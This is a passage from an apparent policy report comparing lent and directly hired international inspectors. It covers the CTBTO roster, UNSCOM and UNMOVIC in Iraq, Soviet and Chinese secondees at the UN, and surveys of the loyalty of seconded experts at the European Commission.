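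But the assumption of independence is too optimistic. A suspected nuclear test would create urgent work at the defence laboratories and monitoring centres that employ many of these specialists, so those employers would want to keep them. Governments friendly to the inspected state might also withhold their inspectors together. The guidance for the third cycle called for a commitment to attend training, which is easier to give than a commitment to release someone during an international crisis.

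The CTBTO could prepare for this by asking employers to agree release terms in advance and by holding unannounced drills in which inspectors had to report within days. A drill would show how many of the 170 could actually come, without needing a field site or 150 tonnes of equipment. The closest precedent is UNMOVIC, a UN inspectorate for Iraq that also trained a roster.

### Returning to a government employer

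Governments have more influence over roster inspectors than over the IAEA's directly hired staff. A state nominates the inspector, often employs them, and can remove them from the roster by withdrawing the designation. The treaty bars roster inspectors from taking outside instructions, but the staff regulations, which require an oath and prohibit pay or gifts from governments, apply only to people the Executive Secretary appoints. A roster inspector could therefore be drawing a ministry salary while working in the field alongside secretariat staff.

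A disloyal inspector could do only limited harm, because much of the evidence consists of instrument readings and samples that colleagues from other countries can check. Such an inspector could more easily influence where the team looked. To cover 1,000 square kilometres in 60 days, a team would have to search about 17 square kilometres a day, so it would have to choose which places to examine closely. An inspector who wanted to protect the host state could argue for searching the wrong places without falsifying anything. The Director-General could reduce that risk by having inspectors from rival countries plan the search together and record why they ruled out each area.

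## Iraq: inspectors lent to UNSCOM and inspectors employed by UNMOVIC

Between 1991 and 2003 the United Nations sent two successive inspectorates to Iraq, with nearly the same task but different kinds of staff. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) borrowed its specialists from governments, which kept paying them. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), hired its own inspectors and trained a roster of others it could employ for a mission. The Security Council made the change after reports that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. Because both worked in the same country, they allow an unusually close comparison of lent and directly hired inspectors, although much else changed between them.

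### Borrowing a staff in 1991

The Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991, at the end of the Gulf War. Under resolution 687, Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. UNSCOM had to find these weapons and see them destroyed, while the IAEA dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme. States were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and no international body inspected for biological weapons or missiles, so UNSCOM had no existing inspectorate to draw on. In its first months it had about a dozen officers and experts at its New York headquarters, according to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007).

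Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, asked governments for staff, and they sent specialists from defence laboratories and advisers who had worked on the chemical weapons talks in Geneva. Ewen Buchanan, a British member of UNSCOM's staff, said in *Yale-UN Oral History Interview Ewen Buchanan* (2001) that governments supplied and paid the professionals, while the UN paid the secretaries, accounts staff and travel clerks. The UN also gave inspectors about $100 a day for hotels and other local costs in Iraq.

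Most of these specialists were both seconded and donor-paid. Buchanan was donor-paid but not seconded, because he had already left the British Foreign Office when a former colleague there offered him the job and a salary. In 1998 more than 60 people worked at UNSCOM's headquarters, and governments had lent over 40 of them. Governments had also lent most of the inspectors at its centre in Baghdad, where up to 100 people worked.

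In Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000), Ekéus said UNSCOM borrowed inspectors partly because the UN did not want to create a permanent bureaucracy. That was reasonable in 1991 because, as Buchanan recalled, people expected the job to take six months. UNSCOM also lacked money. The Security Council had decided that Iraq should pay for the inspections, but until 1996 Iraq refused to sell oil on the UN's terms. UNSCOM relied on frozen Iraqi assets and gifts from governments, and in October 1996 Ekéus warned that it might have to start closing down the following January.

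Iraqi oil sales then solved the funding problem. UNSCOM received 0.8 per cent of the proceeds, which at first came to about $16 million every six months and roughly covered its cash costs. When the Council let Iraq sell more oil, UNSCOM's income rose above its spending. Employing the 40 lent specialists at headquarters directly, at an assumed $150,000 each, would have cost $6 million a year, about a fifth of UNSCOM's cash costs. A lack of money therefore does not explain why UNSCOM was still borrowing most of its specialists in 1998. It had probably grown used to an arrangement that worked quickly and cost it little.

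Unlike UNSCOM, the IAEA already had an inspectorate. Hans Blix, its Director General at the time, recalled in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Hans Blix* (2000) that finding experts for its Iraq "action team" had not been very difficult, because the agency employed people who understood uranium enrichment and reprocessing. It moved some of them from the safeguards department to the new team and brought in a former head of its research department. Its first inspection took place in May 1991, a month before UNSCOM's first.

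The action team still relied on UNSCOM for aircraft, the Baghdad office and the choice of which undeclared sites to inspect. The IAEA's experienced staff had also missed Iraq's secret enrichment programme before the war, when their inspections covered only the material Iraq declared. A permanent staff let the agency start quickly, but finding the secret programme required wider rights of access and outside information.

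### What the lent specialists made possible

Buchanan said of UNSCOM's recruitment, "We just asked people to come and they came," whereas the IAEA's ordinary recruitment takes months. UNSCOM could ask a government for a photo interpreter for six months, or for a set of computers, without going through the UN's personnel and purchasing departments. Buchanan thought other UN staff envied this freedom and distrusted the people who had it.

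Governments also employed nearly everyone with the necessary skills. Charles Duelfer, whom the US State Department seconded to UNSCOM as deputy head in 1993, made this point in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000). UNSCOM knew that many of its experts came from national security establishments, and Duelfer asked where else anyone would find a specialist in ballistic missiles.

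Governments could lend UNSCOM experts quickly, but its managers first had to know which experts to ask for. UNSCOM had no full-time biologist until 1994, which Duelfer called "a big oversight". Its staff had concentrated on the missiles and chemical weapons that Iraq was known to have. When they looked more closely at biology, they learned that Iraq had imported tons of growth medium, a material for culturing bacteria that laboratories normally buy by the kilogram. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme.

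Lending also gave UNSCOM access to national intelligence. The United States flew U-2 reconnaissance aircraft over Iraq for UNSCOM, at a cost of about $7 million a year that the UN never repaid. In 1994 Israeli experts began to share what they knew. In Bahrain, where inspection teams assembled, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran an office called Gateway that offered maps, briefings and secure rooms. In February 1995 Duelfer used contacts in Washington to arrange an interview with Wafiq al-Samarra'i, a former head of Iraqi military intelligence. Al-Samarra'i described weapons that Iraq had kept and documents that the inspectors could look for.

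UNSCOM could have received some of this help with a staff of its own, since governments also give information to the IAEA, which employs its inspectors. But Duelfer was valuable to Ekéus partly because he knew Washington and could tell him which part of the US government was behind a message and what officials there really wanted.

UNSCOM achieved a great deal with these inspectors. *Enforcing WMD Treaties* (Rosenberg, 2004) describes a letter that the head of Iraq's monitoring directorate wrote in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected. It listed the weapons projects that Iraq had hidden from the inspectors and that Kamel might reveal. Experienced American and European investigators believed the letter was authentic. Between 1995 and 1998, UNSCOM found and destroyed every item on the list.

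### High turnover and too many Westerners

In UNSCOM's first three years, governments lent people for a few months to a year, so the staff's average experience was probably six months or less. By 1993 UNSCOM had recognised that it needed people for longer, because they had to know the history of the weapons programmes to notice what was missing from Iraq's declarations.

Turnover was even higher among visiting inspectors, who came for one mission at a time. Most took part in only one or two inspections. UNSCOM tried to bring the best ones back, but could do so only if they were free and their governments agreed to release them again. As a result, a small core of repeat visitors held much of UNSCOM's institutional knowledge.

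Borrowing inspectors also skewed the mix of nationalities. Buchanan acknowledged "a bias toward western Anglo-Saxon teams". Other governments had told UNSCOM that they had no suitable experts, could not spare them or could not afford to lend them. When governments pay the salaries of the experts they lend, countries that can afford to lend will be over-represented even if nobody intends it.

The United States treated the deputy's post as its own from the start, and by 1997 this had become a political problem. Iraq was complaining about the number of "Anglo-Saxons", and that autumn it ordered the American inspectors to leave. Russia then proposed, unsuccessfully, that UNSCOM have five deputies, one from each permanent member of the Security Council. This would have shared influence among the five powers without making the staff independent of them.

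### Whom the lent staff served

Ekéus told Arms Control Today that UNSCOM's lent specialists formally had the same duties as other UN field staff. Their contracts barred them from taking instructions from governments and from disclosing information without permission. But when an interviewer asked Duelfer how much of UNSCOM's information had reached governments through their nationals, he replied, "Frankly, a lot." Buchanan thought such leaks were impossible to police.

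Some of this sharing was legitimate. If UNSCOM wanted Russian experts to assess a captured missile engine, it had to show them the engine. Much of the rest probably happened when people returned to their defence ministries and laboratories and talked about their work. The ban on disclosure still applied to them, but UNSCOM could hardly enforce it.

Duelfer's own case shows how hard it is to judge a seconded official's loyalty. When he said "we" while describing the interview with al-Samarra'i, the interviewer asked whether he meant the Americans or UNSCOM. "I had a divided mind on this," he answered, before adding that it had been an UNSCOM interview. Yet in November 1995 he put pressure on his own government on UNSCOM's behalf. The United States had failed to provide the help it had promised for an inspection, and he urged Ekéus to cancel the inspection as a message to Washington. Ekéus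 did so, and the help improved.

Duelfer also argued that lent staff were easier to discipline than UN employees. If one of them misused information, UNSCOM could telephone their government and have them sent home within two days. A UN employee could appeal, and managers might have no evidence they could use. Duelfer was certain that Iraq had paid at least one person on the UN payroll to inform on UNSCOM. But the accusation might have rested on the word of a defector in another country, so managers could do little more than keep such a person away from sensitive material.

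The argument is persuasive for staff who sell secrets to the inspected state, because the lending government will want them removed. It is much weaker for staff who pass information to the lending government, which has no reason to punish them.

UNMOVIC later concluded that it had sometimes been "difficult to demonstrate objectively" that lent personnel answered only to UNSCOM. Even an inspector who was entirely loyal to UNSCOM, and could prove it to Ekéus, could not prove it to Iraq while a British or American ministry was paying his salary.

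### The spying reports

Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying since 1991. The accusation became more plausible after Kamel's defection, when UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq was hiding its weapons. The security services and the Special Republican Guard, which also protected Saddam Hussein, did most of the hiding. The same information about their movements could therefore help inspectors find a missile or help a foreign government find Saddam.

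In 1998 and 1999 the accusation spread beyond Iraq. American newspapers, including the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe*, published detailed reports that US intelligence had used UNSCOM for its own ends. Scott Ritter, an American who had been one of UNSCOM's best-known inspectors, made similar accusations in public. Buchanan distinguished the charge that UNSCOM had knowingly collected information for the United States from the charge that the United States had used UNSCOM's operations without UNSCOM's knowledge. The public record supports some claims better than others.

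| Claim | What those involved said | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lent staff told their own governments what they had learned | Duelfer and Ekéus both acknowledged that this happened | Admitted |
| UNSCOM collected electronic signals as well as photographs, to see how Iraq moved hidden weapons | Duelfer acknowledged it and defended it as part of the inspectors' job | Admitted, for disarmament purposes |
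| UNSCOM knowingly gathered information for unrelated American purposes | Richard Butler, the Australian who succeeded Ekéus, said he had authorised nothing of the kind | Denied and unproven |
| US intelligence used UNSCOM's operations without its knowledge | US officials declined to discuss it; Butler said that it would have been clearly wrong | Neither denied nor proven |

All these witnesses had an interest in the answer. Duelfer and Butler were defending their own conduct, and Buchanan felt the reports had been unfair to thousands of people who had done dangerous work honestly. But he also said he did not know how much of the reporting was true, and noted that no American official had dismissed it as nonsense. Blix, who by then led UNSCOM's successor, had not investigated and spoke of allegations without proof.

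According to Blix, the unproven allegations, Ritter's campaign and the news of UNSCOM's close cooperation with Israel gave it a bad name, and many members of the Security Council no longer thought it could do the job. UNSCOM could not clear itself by pointing to its staffing, because governments paid most of its professionals and one of the accused governments had chosen the candidates for its second-highest post.

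The spying reports were only one reason inspections ended. Duelfer thought that in August 1998 Iraq gave up on getting sanctions relief from the Security Council, because it expected the United States to block it, and decided to try to erode the sanctions gradually instead. Iraq then blocked further disarmament work, and on 31 October it stopped cooperating altogether. UNSCOM withdrew on 16 December as the United States and Britain began to bomb Iraq, and it never returned.

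### The General Assembly restricts free staff

While UNSCOM was still borrowing its specialists, the UN's members restricted the practice elsewhere in the organisation. The General Assembly passed resolutions on gratis personnel in September 1997 and June 1998. The UN Secretariat put them into effect through an instruction to managers, the United Nations' *Gratis personnel* (1999). Under these rules, the Secretary-General may accept people whom governments supply free of charge only in two exceptional cases:

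- The UN needs very specialised expertise that it does not have. Such a person may be accepted at first for up to a year.
- The UN has a new or larger task and needs urgent help before the Assembly has approved a budget for it. Such a person may stay until six months after the expected date of approval, and longer only with the Assembly's consent.

The instruction does not state the objections that led to the limits, but its terms suggest them. Managers must tell every member state about a need for staff and choose from as wide a range of countries as possible, which would address a complaint that a few governments were filling posts by private arrangement. Poorer countries had the most reason to object because they could not afford to provide staff free of charge, and each of them has the same vote in the Assembly as the United States.

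Other rules protect the UN's own staff and its independence. Gratis personnel may not replace staff in approved posts or, with narrow exceptions, supervise them. They may not apply for a UN post for six months after they leave, so a government cannot use a free loan to give its candidate an advantage. They must not take instructions from outside the UN. But either the UN or the donor can end the arrangement with a month's notice, so the donor can recall someone whose work it dislikes.

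The instruction exempted UNSCOM, which was staffed under a separate arrangement from April 1991. If the limits had applied to it, UNSCOM could still have started with lent specialists under the second exception. It would then have had to replace most of them with UN staff once its budget was secure, from about 1997. The limits took effect in June 1999, nearly six months after UNSCOM left Iraq.

### UNMOVIC hires its own inspectors

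The Security Council created UNMOVIC on 17 December 1999 through Resolution 1284, with Russia, France and China abstaining. The Council kept Iraq's duty to disarm and the inspectors' rights of access, and offered to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated for 120 days. Secretary-General Kofi Annan first proposed Ekéus to lead UNMOVIC, but the Council did not agree, and Blix came out of retirement to take the post.

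Blix's plan for the organisation followed the advice of a panel, led by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim, that had reviewed UNSCOM's work. Staff had to have UN contracts, which made them international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter. UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2003) presents this as a difference from UNSCOM. UNMOVIC paid its staff from the same 0.8 per cent of Iraqi oil revenue, so no government paid an inspector's salary. The only exceptions were a few lent specialists, such as medical and communications personnel.

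Governments also no longer knew automatically which of their citizens worked for UNMOVIC. In October 2002 a British minister told Parliament that seven UK nationals were working full-time for UNMOVIC "as far as we are aware" (Hansard, 2002). UNMOVIC did not have to tell the government that it intended to employ British citizens or what their qualifications were.

Governments still helped find candidates. In early 2000 Blix wrote to every country's mission in New York to ask for names, and received many from Russia, China, France, Italy and elsewhere. A government could put forward someone it trusted, as donors do with the IAEA's cost-free experts. But UNMOVIC chose among all the candidates and paid those it hired, and no government had to approve an extension.

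Ekéus and Blix disagreed about how much this mattered. Ekéus thought it was wrong to call UNMOVIC "more of a UN operation", since UNSCOM's staff had signed the same undertakings and both bodies were funded with Iraqi money. Blix called the difference subtle but real. Ekéus was right that the written duties were the same, but Blix was concerned with appearances as much as conduct. He thought an organisation acting for the whole world should not look like "an appendix" of one member state.

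UNMOVIC also trained a roster of inspectors from more than 50 countries. It called them up on short-term UN contracts, so in the field they had the same employer and duties as the permanent staff. The CTBTO's roster lacks this protection. All UNMOVIC inspectors had to complete its training before they inspected, whereas UNSCOM's had mostly learned on the job. The first course lasted four weeks in the summer of 2000 and took just over 40 people.

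According to Rosenberg, the roster had about 370 people by early 2004, and they could be mobilised within one or two weeks. This is some evidence that employers would release inspectors quickly, but UNMOVIC's experience was not a hard test. Iraq kept the inspectors out until November 2002, so UNMOVIC had nearly three years to recruit and train before its first inspection.

### New rules for intelligence

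Blix changed both whom the inspectorate employed and how it handled intelligence. He thought UNSCOM had received intelligence through too many channels. At UNMOVIC, governments had to give it to Blix or to a single office, and UNMOVIC would give them nothing in return. In Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* (2000), Blix said that anyone found working for another agency at the same time would be thrown out.

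Blix admitted that information could not flow entirely one way, since UNMOVIC might have to tell governments what it wanted to know. Such questions could reveal something about what the inspectors suspected, but a government learned far less from them than from having its own employee among the inspectors.

UNMOVIC also bought most of its own equipment, whereas member states had supplied UNSCOM's equipment and usually sent their own people to operate it. UNSCOM sent its samples to national laboratories, sometimes to only one, and Iraq disputed several of the results.

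UNMOVIC's inspectors depended less on individual governments than UNSCOM's had, but its leader had less freedom from the Security Council as a whole. Under resolution 1284, the Council took a much larger part in managing UNMOVIC than it had in managing UNSCOM, according to a report of a Washington Institute policy forum. The report argued that UNMOVIC could succeed only with political support in the Council.

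### A thousand inspections in 2002 and 2003

UNMOVIC and the IAEA returned to Iraq in November 2002. Over about three months they carried out roughly 1,000 inspections and found no convincing evidence of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. At its peak UNMOVIC had about 120 inspectors and 65 support staff in the field and in New York, from about 60 countries.

The inspectors found that Iraq's declarations about its sites for 1998 to 2002 were accurate and that much of the equipment was too decayed even for civilian use. They also visited places that foreign intelligence agencies had identified, including sites that US Secretary of State Colin Powell mentioned to the Security Council in February 2003, and found nothing there. The UN withdrew the teams before the US-led invasion in March.

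The United States then searched Iraq itself, mainly through the Iraq Survey Group, which had 1,400 specialists and could go anywhere without the Iraqi government's permission. In October 2003 its leader, David Kay, told Congress that it had not yet found stocks of banned weapons. Kay resigned in January 2004 and said the group had expected to find large chemical and biological stocks but had not. The group reported no significant steps towards nuclear weapons after 1991 and only weak evidence of biological research. Apart from a modest missile programme and what Iraq's scientists knew, there had been little for UNMOVIC to find.

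### Did UNMOVIC lose too much experience?

Some specialists feared that the new rules would deprive UNMOVIC of the people who knew Iraq best. According to the Washington Institute, some Council members wanted to placate Iraq by keeping experienced arms control professionals out of UNMOVIC, and Blix was resisting them. Ekéus said UNSCOM's personnel were of the highest quality imaginable.

Much of that experience had gone before Blix arrived. He estimated in June 2000 that at least two-thirds of UNSCOM's staff had left, most of them after the Baghdad operation collapsed at the end of 1998. Lent staff return to their employers when the work stops, so UNSCOM would have lost many of its people during the long interruption whatever Blix decided. Those who remained had to compete with outside applicants. Some governments wanted a completely new staff, but Blix insisted on "innovation and institutional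 memory".

UNMOVIC also took over UNSCOM's archives and built a central database from them. Some of its inspectors in 2002 had worked in Iraq before 1998 and could see how far the country's factories had declined. UNMOVIC did lose experience, but this does not seem to have led it to a wrong conclusion.

The effect of looser intelligence ties is harder to judge. UNMOVIC lost little by keeping its distance from foreign intelligence agencies in 2003, because much of what those agencies believed was wrong. But in the 1990s, when Iraq was hiding weapons, UNSCOM had gained a great deal from defectors, aerial photographs and Israeli experts. If Iraq had still had a hidden stockpile in 2002, UNMOVIC might have missed it because of its weaker links to intelligence agencies.

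Governments had relied on the inspectors too. Washington had received information from inspections for years. American officials told the *New York Times* that US intelligence was essentially blind in Iraq after UNSCOM left in 1998, and that analysts had to extrapolate from what they had known then. US agencies continued to assume that the weapons were there.

### Why staffing alone cannot explain the difference

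UNSCOM ended in scandal, while later searches largely confirmed UNMOVIC's findings. The two bodies faced very different conditions, so UNMOVIC's better record may not be due to its inspectors' UN contracts.

The most important difference was that Iraq was hiding weapons from UNSCOM, but those weapons were gone by the time UNMOVIC arrived. Every successful UNSCOM inspection therefore risked a confrontation. The weapons were gone largely because UNSCOM had destroyed them or supervised their destruction. Rosenberg and Kay also credited sanctions, which had kept Iraq from rebuilding its programmes. An inspectorate made up entirely of lent staff might also have found nothing in 2002.

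UNMOVIC had other advantages, including a secure income from the beginning, years to prepare, and UNSCOM's records. It also worked in Iraq for only a few months, while UNSCOM had spent more than seven years there. The spying reports appeared towards the end of that time, and UNMOVIC might have faced a similar dispute if it had stayed as long. Iraq also had a strong reason to cooperate in late 2002, because it was facing invasion.

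The IAEA's action team provides a partial check, because it worked in Iraq during the same years as UNSCOM and drew largely on the agency's own staff. Iraq still obstructed its inspectors. In June 1991 Iraqis fired shots to stop a nuclear team from photographing trucks, and in September they held an IAEA team in a car park for four days. But the IAEA had fewer conflicts with Iraq than UNSCOM did, and its reputation suffered much less during the 1990s.

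Blix thought the IAEA's more correct style might have helped. He had led the agency, so this was partly a judgement on his own work. The nuclear task was also easier in one respect, because radioactive material leaves traces that are hard to remove. By 1997 the IAEA reported that it understood the whole Iraqi nuclear programme, while UNSCOM still had large gaps in its knowledge of biological weapons. Iraq had fewer nuclear secrets left to protect, so it had less reason to obstruct the IAEA's inspectors.

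UN contracts removed a real conflict of interest and made it harder to accuse UNMOVIC's inspectors of working for a government, but they did not make governments accept the inspectors' findings. Iraq had rejected UNSCOM's findings partly because governments employed its staff. Nobody could make that complaint about UNMOVIC in 2003, yet the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons that the inspectors had been unable to find.

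## Loyalty of officials seconded to the UN and the European Commission

Much of the evidence about lent inspectors in Iraq comes from people defending their own conduct. Better evidence on divided loyalty comes from outside arms control, from the UN Secretariat and the European Commission. The Soviet Union and China kept close control of the nationals they lent to the UN, and two of the resulting disputes reached international judges. At the Commission, researchers surveyed hundreds of officials whose home employers still paid them and found that they generally felt more attached to the Commission than to their own countries.

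### Soviet officials at the UN

For decades the Soviet government let its nationals join the UN Secretariat only on secondment, with fixed-term contracts. For many posts, the Secretary-General chose from a very short list of candidates from Moscow, according to *“Exclusive Preserves” and the New Soviet Policy Toward the UN Secretariat* (Meron, 1991). When one Soviet national left such a post, another took over. The United States and other influential countries also treated some senior posts as their own, but the Soviet Union did so most persistently.

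The fullest account of how Moscow managed these officials comes from its adversary, the United States. *Soviet Presence in the UN Secretariat* (1985), a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence report written by US intelligence agencies, counts 773 Soviet nationals in UN bodies in 1984, 69 of them at the IAEA. According to the agencies, Soviet ministries nominated candidates, the KGB investigated their backgrounds and the Communist Party's Central Committee approved each one.

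Once in post, officials took instructions from the Soviet mission to their UN body, and the mission also evaluated their work. They had to report every contact with a foreigner, including meetings at work. They handed their entire UN salary to a clerk at the mission and received back what a Soviet diplomat of the same rank earned, plus 10 per cent. The Soviet government made about $20 million a year from this. The agencies estimated that a quarter of the officials were intelligence officers and said that all the others had to help the KGB when asked.

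Soviet officials seconded to the UN swore the same oath as other international civil servants, but their government controlled their pay, appraisals and next jobs, since they rotated between UN bodies and Soviet ministries. An official who refused an instruction from the government probably risked their career.

The American agencies had an interest in making Soviet staff look bad, and outsiders could check few of the agencies' sources. But other evidence supports parts of their account. Moscow openly insisted on secondment, and Chinese staff later complained that their government was demanding their salaries too. The agencies accused Soviet staff at the IAEA of collecting Western technology and monitoring other countries' nuclear programmes, but did not allege that anyone had altered an inspection finding.

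In 1988 Moscow announced that its nationals could take long-term UN posts, but by the end of 1990 only nine of the 194 Soviet nationals in posts the UN distributes by geography were career staff. About 500 of the Secretariat's professional staff were on secondment from governments that year, about 430 of them from just seven states.

### Yakimetz: the Soviet Union refuses an extension

Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet translator, joined the UN on a five-year contract in 1977 after the Soviet mission recommended him. He later moved to a planning office. In December 1982 the UN extended his contract by a year, noting that he was on secondment from the Soviet government.

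The International Court of Justice's *Application for Review of Judgement No. 333* (1987) describes what followed. On 8 February 1983 the head of Yakimetz's office told him that the office hoped to keep him longer. By about then, the Soviet authorities had chosen his replacement and wanted Yakimetz to train that person. He applied for leave to do this in Moscow, but the UN refused. On 9 February he applied for asylum in the United States, and the next day he resigned from all his Soviet government positions.

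The UN put Yakimetz on leave with full pay and barred him from its buildings. In June 1983 it promoted him. In November, without consulting the head of his office, it told him that it would not extend his contract again. The head of his office called this "extraordinary". An aide to the Secretary-General told the *New York Times* that an extension required Soviet consent and that "the Soviets refused".

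Yakimetz relied on a General Assembly resolution that promised staff "every reasonable consideration" for a career appointment after five years of good service. He argued that the Secretary-General could not have considered him properly while believing that Moscow had a veto. The UN Administrative Tribunal, which then heard disputes between the UN and its staff, rejected his claim in June 1984. A UN committee asked the International Court of Justice to review the judgment.

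The court's advisory opinion of May 1987 left the result standing. As the summary by the United Nations (1987) explains, the tribunal had treated an extension and a career appointment differently:

- Extending a secondment required the lending government's consent, so Yakimetz had no right to an extension.
- No law prevented the Secretary-General from offering him a career appointment, but the Secretary-General had no duty to offer one.

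The tribunal had also accepted the Secretary-General's assurance that Yakimetz had received reasonable consideration, without asking when or how. The court found that this was not an error of law under the UN Charter. It did not decide whether the tribunal had judged the facts correctly, because its task was not to retry the case.

The judges agreed unanimously that the tribunal had addressed whether there was a legal obstacle to Yakimetz's further employment. They divided 11 to 3 on whether it had misapplied the Charter. Schwebel (1987), one of the three dissenters, thought the central question was whether Yakimetz had in fact received every reasonable consideration (*Application for Review*). Knox (1991), writing from the US State Department, called the court's opinion "poorly reasoned" in a note, *Qiu v. Secretary-General of the United Nations*.

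The outcome gave seconded officials a reason to stay on good terms with their governments. Yakimetz had cut his official ties with Moscow and his managers praised his work, but the UN could still let him go without showing how it had considered keeping him.

### Qiu, Zhou and Yao: a secondment that existed only on paper

Rong Qiu, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao transcribed Chinese speeches at UN meetings. They joined in 1984 on five-year appointments, after a UN training course in Beijing. Their letters of appointment described them as on secondment from the Chinese government. According to the UN Administrative Tribunal's *Judgement No. 482*, their department recommended all three in spring 1989 for probationary appointments, the usual first step towards a UN career. In August the UN instead asked China to extend their secondments for two years. China agreed to extend them only until the end of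 December and said it would propose replacements.

The three men said China wanted them out because they had refused its repeated demands for their salaries. They said three colleagues recruited at the same time were allowed to stay. The three men had also opposed the Chinese government's treatment of student demonstrators in Beijing, and feared for their safety if they went home. They offered to resign from any government post that China thought they held, but the UN let their contracts expire on 31 January 1990.

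The UN gave three reasons. It said that Chinese delegates had to be confident that staff would record their speeches fairly, and that political hostility between colleagues would disrupt the office. It also wanted to preserve a rotation system in which Chinese staff went home and graduates of the Beijing course replaced them.

In May 1990 the tribunal ruled for the three men. It first examined whether they had been seconded. Under its earlier decisions, a seconded official had to have a job to return to and keep the right to promotion and a pension there. The authorities also had to set out the terms in writing, and all parties had to agree to them. The UN could not produce such terms or identify the government jobs from which China had supposedly lent the men. Before the course, Qiu had worked for an export corporation, Yao had taught English and Zhou had been a student.

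The tribunal held that a phrase in a letter of appointment did not create a secondment, so the UN did not need to ask China's permission and could not use China's refusal to justify its decision. It also held that the Secretary-General could consult governments about appointments but could not deny these men careers because China objected. Nobody had complained about their work or conduct, and the tribunal dismissed the UN's fears about their future behaviour as "arbitrary suspicions".

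The tribunal ordered the UN to give them career appointments or pay each three years' net base salary, a year more than the tribunal's normal maximum. They received the appointments, according to Knox. The tribunal did not rule on the money they had already handed to the Chinese mission, because that claim was not part of the case the Secretary-General had agreed to send to it directly.

The judgment gives the most protection to people whose secondment exists only on paper. If the secondment is genuine, the Secretary-General must take the lending government's decision into account. An official with a secure job and pension at home can therefore return to them, but the government also has a say in how long the official stays at the UN. The tribunal thought a rotation system could be lawful if it used genuine secondments and did not rule out career appointments.

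Both governments could wait for the contracts to run out, so neither case concerned a mid-contract recall. Under a more recent UN recruitment manual, *Secondment from government service*, the UN should still obtain a government's agreement before a secondment and before any extension. A lending government therefore has a say at each renewal, as donors do with the IAEA's cost-free experts.

### The European Commission's seconded national experts

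The European Commission, the EU's executive, has borrowed national officials since its earliest days. Jean Monnet, the first president of its forerunner, the High Authority, wanted a small, flexible staff of seconded experts. Permanent officials have since come to dominate the Commission, but in 2011 it still had 1,098 "seconded national experts". Most came from national, regional or local government, and some from companies, other international organisations or non-member countries such as Norway.

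Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol describe the terms of secondment to the Commission in *The Compound Machinery of Government*. The home employer keeps paying the expert's salary. Experts must act only in the Commission's interests and may not accept instructions from their home government, represent the Commission externally or make commitments on its behalf. The maximum stay was four years when the paper was written and six by the time of a larger survey in 2011. The Commission assumes that experts will then return to their old employers.

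Like the experts seconded to the European Commission, UNSCOM's seconded inspectors drew their salaries from home but had a duty to obey the organization they were lent to. The researchers who ran the 2011 survey chose the Commission's seconded experts partly because they seemed less likely than any other Commission personnel to act independently of their governments.

### What the experts told researchers

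Trondal and colleagues studied current and former experts through surveys with 169 respondents and through 50 interviews. They looked for signs of four influences on an expert's decisions: the home government, the Commission's leadership and the EU as a whole, the expert's own department or unit, and professional training. The last three all mattered, and the home government mattered much less. Trondal (2006) had reached a similar conclusion from earlier surveys and interviews.

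Experts' loyalty to the Commission partly faded when they went home, although current and former experts felt strongly loyal to the EU as a whole. An expert who kept secrets out of loyalty to the Commission might therefore guard them less carefully after returning to a ministry, where colleagues would want to hear about the work.

The larger survey ran online from January to April 2011 and went to all 1,098 experts then at the Commission. *Representative Bureaucracy and the Role of Expertise in Politics* (Trondal, Murdoch and Geys, 2015) reports 667 replies, a response rate of 61 per cent. Because some people skipped questions, the published analyses use only about 400 to 450 replies, or roughly 40 per cent of all the experts. These respondents were spread across the Commission's departments in about the same proportions as all the experts.

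*National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence* (Trondal, Murdoch and Geys, 2015) measures experts' attachment with two pairs of questions. The first pair asked how far they felt they acted as a representative of the Commission in their daily work, and how far as a representative of their country's government. Subtracting the second score from the first gave a positive number for people who leaned towards the Commission. The other pair asked how much emphasis they put on the interests of the Commission and of their home country when making a proposal. On both measures, experts were more likely to lean towards the Commission.

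The researchers also tested the "revolving door" theory, which predicts that people who expect to return to their old employer will try to please it, and found only weak support. Experts who felt that the Commission treated them like permanent staff acted more in line with its expectations than those who felt set apart. Equal treatment may build loyalty, but people already committed to the Commission may also fit in better and feel more accepted.

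Nationality still made some difference. Murdoch, Trondal and Geys report in *Representative bureaucracy* that experts from countries that wanted national governments to keep more power over policy were more likely to see themselves as representatives of their own government. Experts from federal states felt less attached to both their country and the Commission, perhaps because some were loyal to a region instead.

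Trondal, Murdoch and Geys concluded in *On Trojan Horses*, their main article on the survey, that the experts were likely to be "relatively independent from member state influence". The title refers to the fear that governments use seconded officials to influence the Commission from inside.

### How far the surveys apply to inspectors

These results depend on what officials said about themselves. The rules required experts to serve the Commission, so they knew which answer was expected, and someone secretly taking instructions from a ministry would be unlikely to admit it in a survey. Fleischer notes in *Oil in the Wheels of the Executive Order* that earlier research on these experts consists mostly of case studies and attitude surveys. A stronger test would compare what experts wrote or recommended with what their governments wanted.

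Exaggerated claims of loyalty are less of a problem for the revolving-door result. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the difference between people who expected to go home and people who did not would stay the same. But people who expected to go home may have exaggerated more, which would hide some of the effect.

Officials who apply to work in Brussels probably like the EU more than their colleagues do, so they may already have been loyal when they arrived. Their loyalty would still help the Commission, but another organisation could not expect the same if governments ordered reluctant people to join it. The 39 per cent who did not reply may also have been less attached to the Commission than those who did.

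The greatest difference is in what the home government could gain. An expert at the Commission might work on food safety or research policy, where the home government may have no strong view, while an inspector in a rival state could learn military or commercial secrets that it badly wants. The surveys also did not cover the EU's diplomatic service, where national foreign policy is more directly at stake.

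Soviet officials faced much greater pressure than the Commission's experts did. The Soviet government took its officials' salaries, supervised their daily work and could make disobedience dangerous. An inspectorate that borrowed staff from many countries might receive some officials under each level of pressure. The Commission's experience would be a poor guide to how officials from the more controlling governments would behave.

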